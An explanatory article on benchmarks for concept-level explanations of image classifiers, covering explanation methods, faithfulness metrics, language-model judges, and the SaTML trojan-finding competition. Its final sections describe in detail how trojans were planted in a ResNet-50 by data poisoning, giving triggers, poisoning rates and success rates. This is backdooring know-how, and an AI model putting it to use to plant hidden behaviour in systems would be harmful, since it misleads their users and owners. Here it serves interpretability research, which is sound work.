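# Benchmarks and competitions for testing concept-level explanations of image classifiers

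## Concept-level explanations and the terms needed to test them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, its classes. Training on labelled pictures sets millions of internal numbers, which nobody can read as a list of reasons for the classifier's decisions. A concept-level explanation is an attempt to recover some of those reasons in terms that people already use for pictures, such as a fork, a striped texture or a beach in the background. A wrong explanation can look as good as a right one, so benchmarks and competitions in this field use classifiers with a property the organisers already know about, often because they planted it, and test whether an explanation helps a reader identify that property. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, built one such benchmark around twelve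 deliberate faults. A competition at the 2024 Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) reused the benchmark and added four more faults.

### From pixels to class scores

The classifier receives a colour picture as three numbers for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, is therefore 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the numbers the previous layer produced and, in the usual design, sets negative sums to zero. The intermediate numbers are called the network's activations, and training adjusts the weights.

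In a convolutional network, the weights form small filters, often three pixels by three. The network slides each filter across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to a vertical edge anywhere. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Later layers apply their own filters to these maps, so their activations depend on larger areas of the picture and on combinations of simpler patterns. Edges combine into rows of parallel edges, and then perhaps into the prongs of a fork. The design does not require any single activation to match something a person could name.

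Near the end, the network condenses its maps into one list of numbers, h. The last layer turns h into a class score for each class k:

score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

Here w(k) is a list of weights for class k, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add the products", and b(k) is a constant. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score.

Casper and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the web. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that ImageNet's makers had at least ten online workers check each picture and dropped pictures on which the workers disagreed. The standard version has 1,000 classes. ImageNet became famous in 2012, when the convolutional network AlexNet beat its rivals by about 11 percentage points. Each picture has exactly one label, even where several would fit, so a photograph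 labelled as a dish of food may well contain an unlabelled fork.

"Fork" is not among the 1,000 classes, but an ordinary ImageNet classifier still learns to associate forks with food. Casper and colleagues retrained a fifty-layer convolutional network so that forks would push it towards "cicada", the insect. Their network labels only 30.8% of held-out pictures with a fork as "cicada". An idealised classifier that makes the mistake every time is easier to reason about. It labels a plate of pasta as some kind of food, but switches to "cicada" when there is a fork beside the plate. In terms of the formula, the fork changes h in a way that raises the cicada score above all the others.

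### One mistake, four kinds of explanation

The fork is a concept, meaning a visual property that a person can recognise and name. Definitions vary. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common one, a notion that natural language can describe, such as "beak", "red" or "sunny". *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) sets three conditions. Examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, they should resemble one another, and the concept should be important, in the sense that a class's pictures cannot be classified correctly without it. Forks meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the classifier recognises real cicadas without a fork in the picture. A fork is still enough to cause a wrong answer, so anyone looking for faults has to count such things as concepts too.

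A saliency map, also known as a feature attribution, scores every pixel of one picture by its importance for one prediction. For the plate of pasta, a good map would be bright over the fork and dark elsewhere. The viewer still has to supply the concept, because the classifier could be reacting to the fork's outline, to polished metal, or to whatever lies beside a plate. This is why Lee and colleagues contrast concept-based methods with maps that reveal only relevant regions. A map can also expose the fault only if the picture contains a fork, so someone who has collected only photographs of insects would not find it this way.

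Feature synthesis does not need such a picture. A program starts from an arbitrary image or patch and alters it step by step to raise the cicada score. For the faulty classifier, the result might be a greyish patch with rows of prongs mixed with veined wings, since wings also raise the cicada score. A person then has to recognise a fork in the patch. Whether this works depends on how recognisable the patch is, and optimising for a class score does not by itself produce recognisable images.

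Other methods give explanations in words, and many of them rely on a concept activation vector, a direction in the network's activations that stands for a concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the usual method, which feeds the network pictures with and without the concept, collects the activations from one layer, and learns the vector v from the two sets. The method then measures how much a class score rises when the activations move a little way along v. If v is a direction in the list h, just before the last layer, the formula above shows that the rise in the cicada score is proportional to w(cicada) · v. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), which introduced this kind of test, the concept "striped" gets a high score for pictures of zebras.

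Repeating the measurement for many words and sorting the results gives a ranked list. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024), which derives its vectors from text instead of example pictures, includes such lists for an ordinary ImageNet classifier; the one for "bucket" contains "diaper pail", "laundry basket" and "watering can". For the faulty classifier, the cicada list might be "insect", "wing", "fork", "tree bark", "cutlery". A reader would quickly notice that "fork" and "cutlery" don't belong. But the list can only contain words that somebody thought to try, and "fork" is not an obvious word to try for an insect.

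Sparse autoencoders need no candidate words. They are small networks that researchers train on the activations of the network under study. An encoder turns a list of activations into a longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original list from it:

activations ≈ D z + b

Each non-zero entry of z, called a unit, adds its own fixed pattern (a column of D) to the reconstruction. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active units, in the hope that each unit will match one concept. *SPARC* (2025) cites work on convolutional and other vision networks that found units for colours, textures and object parts. The units come without names, so researchers usually name each one by looking at the images that activate it most, as *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes.

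For the fork case, the output might be three units that raise the cicada score, whose top pictures show transparent wings, bark, and forks on tablecloths respectively. But Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClasSAE* that a concept may be split across several units, mixed with other concepts, or absent. "Fork" might then be represented only by one unit for prongs and another for shiny metal, and a reader would have to put the two together. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) write in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the evidence on the units' interpretability is still inconclusive.

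### Faithfulness and plausibility

Explanations of all these kinds can be good in two senses. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language software, but its definitions apply equally well to image classifiers.

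Suppose that the idealised classifier labels a photograph of a picnic "cicada". The photograph shows a rough wooden table with leaves behind it and a fork next to a plate. Removing the fork would change the label, but replacing the table would not, so the explanation "fork" is correct and the explanation "tree bark and leaves" is false. Most people would accept the false explanation, because cicadas sit on trees and weathered wood looks a bit like bark. People who judged the two on appearance alone would choose it over "fork", which sounds like a malfunction of the explanation method.

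This is a problem for the common practice of evaluating explanations by asking people whether they find them good. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure plausibility this way or by comparing the explanation with what human annotators marked as relevant. An annotator marking the evidence for "cicada" in the picnic photograph would be unlikely to mark the fork. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports that several researchers argue such studies capture plausibility, while faithfulness is difficult to assess with participants. Faithfulness can't be read directly from the model either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes this point about language models, whose decision process is not directly observable, so researchers rely on indirect measures with differing assumptions.

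An unfaithful explanation does more harm when it is plausible. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such an explanation can deceive users about how the model behaves. In the fork case, an engineer who believed the explanation about bark might collect more photographs of wooden tables and retrain the classifier without fixing the fault.

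Plausibility also matters, because a perfectly faithful patch of grey prongs that nobody recognises will not help anyone find the fork. Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict in the design of a method. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) explain in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that strong built-in assumptions about what an image should look like may make synthesised pictures easier to recognise, but risk producing sensible-looking features that the classifier never learned.

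"Veined wings" is a plausible explanation of the cicada class, and a faithful one because the classifier does use wings to recognise cicadas, but it is useless to someone looking for the fault. A test that rewards only the answer "fork" therefore measures something narrower than faithfulness. It measures whether a method identifies one particular concept the classifier uses, which the method may miss if other concepts are stronger and more ordinary.

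### What a benchmark and a competition add

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually choose the classifier, the example images and the measure of success themselves. Even without dishonesty, this can produce misleading results. For example, if three out of a hundred synthesised patches happen to look like forks, the paper may show only those three. Casper and colleagues observe that most work on interpretability tools evaluates them in this improvised way, without a common standard.

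A benchmark fixes these choices for everyone. For a classifier, Freiesleben and Zezulka count four components: a learning problem, a standard dataset with a part set aside for evaluation, a metric, and a public ranking. For an explanation method, the problem becomes something like "help a reader find out what makes this network classify an image as a cicada", and the network replaces most of the data. The rules can also cover how examples are chosen. For each synthesis method in their benchmark, Casper and colleagues produced 100 visualisations and used the ten that scored best on the method's own numerical objective, whether or not they were recognisable. Scores can then be compared between methods, but they measure performance only on that task. Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions and separate evidence for them.

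Anyone can read the answers to a published benchmark. A developer who knows that the trigger is a fork can adjust a method until forks appear, perhaps without realizing it. Competitions offer a remedy. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, define a competition as a task with an objective scoring function that independent teams attempt in parallel within a fixed period. They argue that competitions with hidden test data keep answers from leaking into the systems under test. The paper draws on their work at Kaggle, a company that runs competitions, and is about generative AI, so "gold standard" deserves some caution, but the argument about leakage also applies to image classifiers. The SaTML competition kept four of its sixteen answers secret until it was over. The people using the methods also had not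 designed the benchmark and had every reason to do well on it.

### Planting the answer

These tests require someone to know the right answer, and the most direct way to know it is to create it. A planted concept is one that the benchmark's makers have deliberately tied to a classifier's output. In the fork case, Casper and colleagues changed the labels of some training pictures that contained forks to "cicada", and the network learned the association. The planted association is a trojan, the fork is its trigger, and "cicada" is the target class. An explanation method is then run on the network, and a reader who does not know about the fork sees the output. If the reader identifies the fork, the explanation has conveyed something that the makers know to be true of the classifier. The tree-bark story gets no credit, even if it sounds convincing.

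Anyone who turns this idea into an actual test has to settle three questions.

1. What counts as the right answer? "Fork" is right and "tree bark" is wrong, but "cutlery", "spoon" and "pointed metal" all come close. A multiple-choice survey settles the matter in advance through the options that its makers write. With free guesses, somebody has to rule on each near miss.

2. Who or what reads the explanation? Casper and colleagues used human participants and also CLIP, a model that places images and text in one numerical space, so that their similarity can be measured. Chiaburu and colleagues use a large language model, which reads captions of image patches in place of the patches themselves. Software is cheap and tireless. The tools, however, are meant for people, and a program may miss what a person would see at once.

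3. How does the test score closeness to the answer? With eight options, as in the survey of Casper and colleagues, the score can be the share of participants who choose "fork", and blind guessing yields 12.5%. For CLIP it can be the confidence that the model assigns to the correct option. Chiaburu and colleagues have their language model predict, from a description of a unit, how strongly the unit responds to each patch, and then compute the correlation with the true responses. A high correlation shows that the description fits the unit. It leaves open whether the unit has any influence on the cicada score.

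## Judging explanations when nobody knows the right answer

Researchers test most explanation methods on ordinary classifiers, in which nobody has planted a known concept, so they have no right answer to check against. Instead, they ask people to assess the explanation, alter an image and measure how the class score changes, or generate new images from the explanation and check whether the network responds to them. Each test measures something real, but often something narrower than whether the explanation is correct.

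### Asking people

Many concept-level methods explain a single neuron by attaching a short description to it, such as "dogs". A neuron here is one filter's map or one entry of a list such as h. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), perhaps the most common way to test a description is to show people the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them.

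A toy example in the same paper shows how this goes wrong. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron responds to the first three, so the right description is "pet". Raters who see only those three will accept both "pet" and "animal" every time. Their approval rate is the share of activating pictures that show the concept, which Oikarinen and colleagues identify as recall. Precision is the share of pictures with the concept that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that have the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

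| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU gives the correct description, "pet", the highest score on its own, because recall scores the overly general "animal" just as high and precision does the same for the overly narrow "dog".

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, object to a variant in which annotators describe the pictures that most strongly activate a neuron and researchers compare the automatic description with theirs. This measures agreement about only a few pictures, and the neuron may behave differently at lower activations. The comparison also has the plausibility problem from the fork example, where most people would prefer the false explanation about tree bark.

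### Removing pixels and putting them back

Saliency maps can be tested more mechanically. To compute a deletion score for the plate of pasta, a program covers the pixels that the map ranks highest, then the next highest, and so on, and records the cicada score after each step. If the map is bright over the fork, the cicada score should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve of recorded scores counts as good. For an insertion score, the program starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, and an early rise counts as good.

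But the network has never trained on photographs with grey holes in them, so its score may fall because of the hole rather than because the fork is gone. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) traces this objection to work by Hooker and colleagues in 2019. It also cites a later result that a program can optimize for the test directly, by searching for the order of removal that changes the prediction most. The order it finds need not reflect how the classifier works.

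Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from every picture in the dataset, trains a new network on the damaged pictures, and measures how much less accurate that network is than the original. Because the new network is trained on pictures with missing pixels, such pictures are no longer unfamiliar input when it is tested. By this measure, many popular saliency methods did no better than deleting pixels at random.

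But a new network can learn things that the old one ignored. Suppose the original recognises cicadas only by their wings, and a saliency map shows this correctly. If the wings are removed from the images, the new network can learn to use the bodies instead. It then stays accurate, so the map gets a bad score even though it was correct.

Cai and colleagues describe a more specific leak. Saliency maps often give negative scores to pixels that count as evidence for another class. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so strongly negative pixels remain. In their example from the class "kite", some of these pixels lie on the object and still reveal it after 90% of the picture has been removed. When the researchers ranked pixels by the absolute value of their scores, the retrained network's accuracy dropped to 6% below the level for random removal, as expected if the map had identified the relevant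 pixels. They prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and to retrain only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining.

### CoSy: drawing the description

Deletion does not work for a description in words, because a word such as "fork" does not pick out any pixels to delete. CoSy (Concept Synthesis) avoids this problem by generating images from the description. For a neuron described as "fork", it works as follows.

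1. A text-to-image model, by default Stable Diffusion XL, draws a set of pictures from a prompt that contains the word "fork". Kopf and colleagues used fifty pictures per concept in their checks.
2. The network under study processes these pictures and a control set, typically the validation photographs of the dataset it learned from. If the neuron produces a map, the program averages the map into one activation per picture.
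3. The program compares the two lists of activations with two formulas.

The first formula is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC:

AUC = (pairs in which the generated picture has the higher activation) / (all pairs of one generated and one control picture)

An AUC of 1 means that every generated picture activates the neuron more than every control picture does, and 0.5 is the level of chance. The second is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

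MAD = (mean activation on generated pictures − mean activation on control pictures) / (standard deviation on control pictures)

In an invented example, three generated forks produce activations of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.0, and four control photographs produce 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The first fork scores higher than two of the controls, the second higher than three and the third higher than all four. That is 9 of the 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The mean activation is 0.7 for the forks and 0.4 for the controls, and the standard deviation of the control activations is about 0.36, which gives a MAD of about 0.84. If the third fork had produced 10 instead of 1.0, the MAD would rise to about 9.3, but the AUC would not change because it depends only on the order of the activations.

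The method depends on the generated images, so Kopf and colleagues checked those first. They compared two image generators and five prompts on fifty ImageNet classes, using CLIP to measure how closely the generated images resembled real photographs of the same class. They then ran both sets of images through four ImageNet networks. The generated images activated the matching class output slightly more than the photographs did, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied across classes.

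A third check used neurons in the final layer, the only ones whose correct descriptions are more or less known. Each gives the score of one class, so the class name is its correct description. For fifty such neurons in each of the four networks, the correct names received average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names received 0.44 to 0.49. The average MAD was at least 6.46 for correct names and close to zero for random ones. This is good evidence that CoSy can distinguish a correct description from an arbitrary one. It is weaker evidence that CoSy can detect near misses, such as "cutlery" for "fork", which are the more likely error.

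Kopf and colleagues then scored three description methods on hidden neurons, fifty in each of six networks. On one fifty-layer ImageNet network, INVERT averaged an AUC of 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. MILAN's average was 0.65 or below in every network. In an eighteen-layer network examined layer by layer, scores were generally lower in the earlier layers.

MILAN's low score may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN tends to produce descriptions such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which a generator can hardly draw. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that an explanation should be understandable in the first place. INVERT chooses its descriptions by maximising an AUC, which they warn may favour it in these results. CLIP-Dissect had the best MAD score on all the convolutional networks.

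### Scrambling the network

Scores like these also need to be tested. An early test was based on the idea that an explanation of a network should change when the network changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working down to the first, and compared each new saliency map with the original. They also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared that network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

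Plain gradients, which score a pixel by how much a small change in it would change the class score, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A person who saw a crisp outline of a bird might well conclude that the network had used the bird, even though the outline came mostly from the photograph.

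Later critics accept that a map should depend on the weights, but doubt that the test isolates this dependence. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on purpose-built pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, the usual measure of similarity between maps includes their covariance. A map of pure noise has no covariance with any other map, so its similarity is close to the minimum, which counts as an excellent result on the test. Second, scrambling the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whether or not it is scrambled. An accurate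 map should therefore leave the lake dark before and after the scrambling, but this similarity lowers its score.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, clearly beat plain gradients in a test that replaces patches of the picture with blurred copies. The argument about noise does not depend on this comparison, which is weaker evidence because it has the usual problems of removal scores and because five of the six authors had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation.

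The check is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps made before and after scrambling the model's weights, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity shows that the map depends on the weights, but a map of random noise would also pass the check. Researchers have since applied the idea to concept-level methods, using untrained sparse autoencoders as the comparison.

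### Scrambling the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues apply a similar idea to neuron descriptions, but they corrupt the description rather than the network. They express 18 metrics from the literature and standard statistics in a common form. Each metric compares how strongly the neuron responds to each input with whether the concept is present in that input. In the missing-labels test, they erase half of the concept labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. In the extra-labels test, they add labels at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too general.

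Both changes make a correct description worse, so the score should fall. The researchers count how often it falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if its score falls by this much in more than 90% of cases in both tests, for real neurons from eight vision and language settings and for idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Only five metrics pass: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table gives the results on real neurons for some of the 18 metrics. Its last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons with a known function, such as those in the final layer. It shows how consistently each metric scores correct descriptions above incorrect ones (1 is perfect, and guessing gives about 0).

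| Metric | Score falls, missing labels | Score falls, extra labels | Correct above incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| AUC as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| MAD, not divided by the standard deviation | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Most failures involve rare concepts. In another example with invented numbers, ten of 10,000 photographs contain a fork, and a neuron responds to exactly those ten. If five of the ten labels are erased, those five pictures wrongly count as "no fork", along with the 9,990 others. Because they are such a small share of the "no fork" pictures, the AUC only drops from 1 to 0.99975, while the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5.

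This matters for CoSy because its labels are incomplete. Only the generated pictures count as forks, even if some control photographs contain forks too. A metric that is sensitive to missing labels would lower every description's score, so AUC and MAD are sensible choices. But they favour narrow descriptions. If a neuron responds to all cutlery and a method labels it "dessert fork", the generated pictures of dessert forks will activate it strongly and the description will score well, although it omits knives and spoons. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining scores based on generated pictures with a measure of recall on existing ones.

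They present their two tests as necessary but not sufficient for a good metric. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The ranking in the last column is also based on neurons whose function is unusually clear. Hidden neurons that respond to several unrelated things may well be harder to score.

### Language models as judges

Human ratings are slow to collect, so some researchers now use other models in place of the raters. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, August 2026) does this for concept bottleneck models. These classifiers first score a list of named concepts and then compute the class from those scores, so each prediction comes with a concept-level explanation.

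Karadag and colleagues first asked people, mostly students, to compare explanations. For each comparison, a participant saw a photograph, its true class, and the predictions and top concepts of two classifiers, then chose the more useful explanation or declared a tie. Three participants judged each of 900 comparisons. All three agreed on 283 and reached no majority on 109, so people often disagree about which explanation is better.

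Five open-weight models that accept both images and text then rated each explanation separately from 1 to 9, and the researchers added up the five ratings. When people clearly preferred one explanation in a pair, the totals matched their choice 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking. With ties included, agreement was 56.9%, compared with 34.9% for chance. For clear preferences on which all participants agreed, it was 83.3%. The researchers decided against showing a model two explanations side by side because swapping their order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of comparisons, depending on the model.

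These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers selected the best of 21 combinations of judges and rating scales using the same human choices on which they report its agreement. The effect is unlikely to be large, since the summed ratings on the two other scales still reached 67.3% agreement.

The panel's agreement with people shows that it can stand in, imperfectly, for students looking at this display. But neither the students nor the models could see whether the concepts accurately described the classifier's computation. The models' instructions include a criterion called "Concept Faithfulness", but it covers only whether the weights reflect "plausible discriminative importance". For a bottleneck model with the cicada fault, an accurate explanation might list "fork" as the main reason for predicting "cicada". The panel would have good reason to mark that explanation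 down as irrelevant, and one that concealed the fault by listing "wings" and "bark" would score better. Karadag and colleagues caution that a top rank does not prove an explanation fully faithful.

The ranking also goes beyond the human study. The model CaBM comes first on both datasets for which its explanations were available, but the study's participants judged three other classifiers, so nobody has compared CaBM's ratings with human choices. Three of the benchmark's authors also helped create CaBM. These facts don't show that its rank is wrong, but a human check would be easy to add.

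CBX-Bench has only human preference to compare its panel with, whereas Casper and colleagues could mark CLIP's answers against the triggers they had planted.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model for a narrower task, scoring whether a concept picks out similar things in different pictures. To compute the score, the researchers describe the regions that activate the concept using the internal features of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. They then calculate how similar those regions are and subtract the same figure for random regions. Earlier work used human labels of object parts, but these miss many concepts that a network uses, such as a ship's mast in one of the paper's examples. The score can show that a concept is consistent as measured by DINOv2's features, but not whether it matters to the classifier's output, which the researchers measure separately.

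### Circular evidence, and the case for prediction

Cai and colleagues call it a paradox that grading an explanation requires exact knowledge of how the model behaves, when people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Trusting the scores on which respected methods do well does not solve the problem. If researchers adopt a score because it ranks method A first, that ranking is not evidence that A's explanations are right. If A's explanations were wrong, the researchers would have picked a score that favours wrong explanations, and A would still have come first.

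The dispute over ROAR comes close to this. Methods with well-regarded theory behind them scored poorly, so Cai and colleagues looked for a fault in the score, though the fault could just as well have been in the methods. Their argument is still credible because they found a mechanism, the surviving negative pixels, and removing those pixels as well had the effect they predicted. Accepting that evidence doesn't require a prior opinion about saliency methods.

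A score can also be circular when it shares an objective with the method being tested. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes descriptions for a neuron, Stable Diffusion XL generates images of each one, and the method returns the description whose images activate the neuron most. CoSy then scores that description by how strongly the neuron responds to generated images of it. Unsurprisingly, LINE leads on CoSy, with an average AUC of 0.95 across six networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation between a neuron's activations and how well each picture matches the description according to a separate image-and-text model. By that measure, LINE loses to an older method on two of the six networks, both trained to recognise scenes, and leads on the other four. Its advantage is therefore probably real, but less uniform than its CoSy scores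 alone would suggest.

Something similar may happen when researchers introduce a method and its metrics together. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) computes a concept activation vector as the average activation for examples of the concept minus the average for other examples. One of its two new metrics is the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations for test examples of the concept. A vector built from averages is likely to score well on this metric. A vector taken from a trained classifier could score lower even if it separated the concept from everything else perfectly, because it could point in a somewhat different direction.

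Defenders of these scores can reasonably reply that an explanation is useful if it lets someone predict what a network will do with a new picture, whether or not it is the true account in some deeper sense. Oikarinen and colleagues take a similar position, though they do not offer it as an answer to the charge of circularity. They hold that a description of a neuron should be a human-readable approximation of the function from input to activation. This standard does not depend on which methods people already trust, because even a respected method can produce predictions about new pictures that turn out to be false. Some benchmarks build on it directly with a "predictiveness score".

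The reply justifies measuring prediction but leaves two gaps. First, predicting when a neuron is active doesn't show how it affects the class scores. Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework. Second, how much the predictions reveal depends on the pictures used to test them. If every fork in the test set lies beside a plate, "fork" and "plate" predict equally well. Similarly, a large collection of insect photographs would support "insect with veined wings" as an explanation of the idealised cicada classifier, because the collection contains no forks.

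## Planting a concept in a trained classifier

Benchmark makers can plant a concept in their own classifier by altering some of the examples it learns from. If they train it to react to forks, they know about that reaction beforehand and can check any explanation against it, whereas a collection of insect photographs could not reveal it. The technique comes from computer security, where attackers use it to give a network a behaviour its owner did not ask for. This attack is called data poisoning.

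In *What Do You See?*, published two years before the benchmark of Casper and colleagues, Lin, Lee and Celik (2021) trojaned 36 models with triggers that varied in colour, shape, texture, location and size, and tried seven explanation methods on them. Six of the seven failed to highlight the whole trigger. In most of Casper and colleagues' benchmark, the task is instead to find a trigger that the user has never seen.

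Stephen Casper explained the choice of trojans in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). He said that the answer is known, that almost anything can serve as a trigger, and that searching for the trigger resembles ordinary debugging. He added that other tasks, such as predicting what a network will be good at, could make interesting benchmarks for other kinds of tools.

### How one trojan goes in

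Casper and colleagues started with a ResNet-50, a fifty-layer convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet. They chose triggers that looked different from one another and were easy to recognise, because members of the public would later have to identify them. One trigger was a smiley emoji. They drew its target class, "bullfrog", at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so nobody can guess the trigger by thinking about bullfrogs.

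Next, they pasted the smiley into 1 in every 3,000 training pictures and relabeled those pictures as "bullfrog". The patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, or about 8% of its area. ImageNet's standard training set has 1,281,167 pictures, so this rate comes to about 427 poisoned pictures.

They then fine-tuned the network by continuing its training for two epochs (passes through the training set). They planted all sixteen trojans, including the four secret ones, in the same network.

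The 427 pictures are enough, among more than a million, because each has a large effect on training and these effects add up. In the usual form of training, each picture raises the score of its own label with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives to that label. For an ordinary photograph that the network classifies correctly with 90% confidence, the strength is only 0.1. For a photograph of a bus with a smiley on it, now labelled "bullfrog", p starts near 0, so the strength is near 1. The poisoned pictures show buses, dogs, teapots and much else, but they all contain the smiley, so their effects add up wherever the network responds to smileys.

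Casper and colleagues made two measurements afterwards. The first was the trojan success rate, on pictures from the validation set, which the network had not trained on:

success rate = (pictures with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class) / (all pictures with the trigger)

For the smiley this was 95.8%. The second was accuracy on clean validation images, which fell by 2.9 percentage points. In an earlier preprint, Casper and colleagues reported a loss below 2 points and higher success rates for some trojans. The figures here come from the published version.

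### Patches, styles and natural features

The smiley is a patch trojan, in which the trigger is a small picture pasted into a larger one. The benchmark has three other disclosed patches.

A style trojan responds to the look of the whole picture. The makers use style transfer, which redraws one picture with the colours and textures of another but tries to keep its layout, so that a piggy bank keeps its outline but looks as if it is made of jellybeans. They restyled and relabelled 1 in 3,000 pictures here too. Casper told AXRP that style transfer is hard to do consistently. Sometimes the style wipes out most of what was recognisable, and sometimes it hardly shows.

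To plant a natural-feature trojan, Casper and colleagues changed only the labels of training pictures. They ran an object detector, a network that finds particular objects in pictures, over the training set to find photographs containing a fork. They set the detector's confidence threshold so that it selected about 1 in every 1,500 pictures, and relabelled those as "cicada". That is about 854 pictures for each trigger (1,281,167 ÷ 1,500), twice as many as for a patch. They consider this kind perhaps the most realistic of the three, because ordinary networks pick up biases from their data in a similar way.

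Half of the patch and style trojans are universal, so the trigger works in any picture. The other half are class-universal and work only in pictures of one source class, which Casper and colleagues also chose at random. For example, a green star makes the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan, but it is not supposed to change the label of a teapot. They included class-universal trojans because some failures of neural networks come from a combination of features rather than a single one.

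A combination is harder to plant. If stars appeared only on wallets in the training data, the network could predict "orangutan" perfectly from the star alone. The makers therefore put the same star on one picture from another class for every poisoned wallet, and kept that picture's correct label. A network that relied on the star alone would be wrong on half of the pictures with stars. The network can't rely on the wallet alone either, because wallets without a star are still labelled "wallet". A weighted sum can satisfy both requirements. In an invented example, the star adds 3 points to the orangutan score, the wallet adds 3, and "orangutan" needs 5 to win.

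The rate of 1 in 3,000 must refer to the whole training set, because no ImageNet class has more than 1,300 training pictures. If it applies to each trojan separately, as the published paper states for natural features, about a third of all wallet pictures contained a green star. By calculation, the twelve disclosed trojans together would account for about 6,800 relabelled pictures, or 0.5% of the training set, plus about 1,700 balancing pictures.

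| Trigger | Kind | Works in pictures of | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | anything | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | anything | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | anything | vizsla (a dog breed) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | anything | ice cream | 100% |
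| Jellybeans | Style | piggy banks | ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | ladles | capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | anything | cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | anything | bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | anything | cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | anything | spoonbill | 42.8% |

### What a success rate near 30% means

Trojans triggered by natural features were much weaker than the others, even though they used twice as many poisoned pictures. Casper told AXRP that this was because forks and apples vary in shape, orientation and position far more than a patch does, and because the object detector made mistakes.

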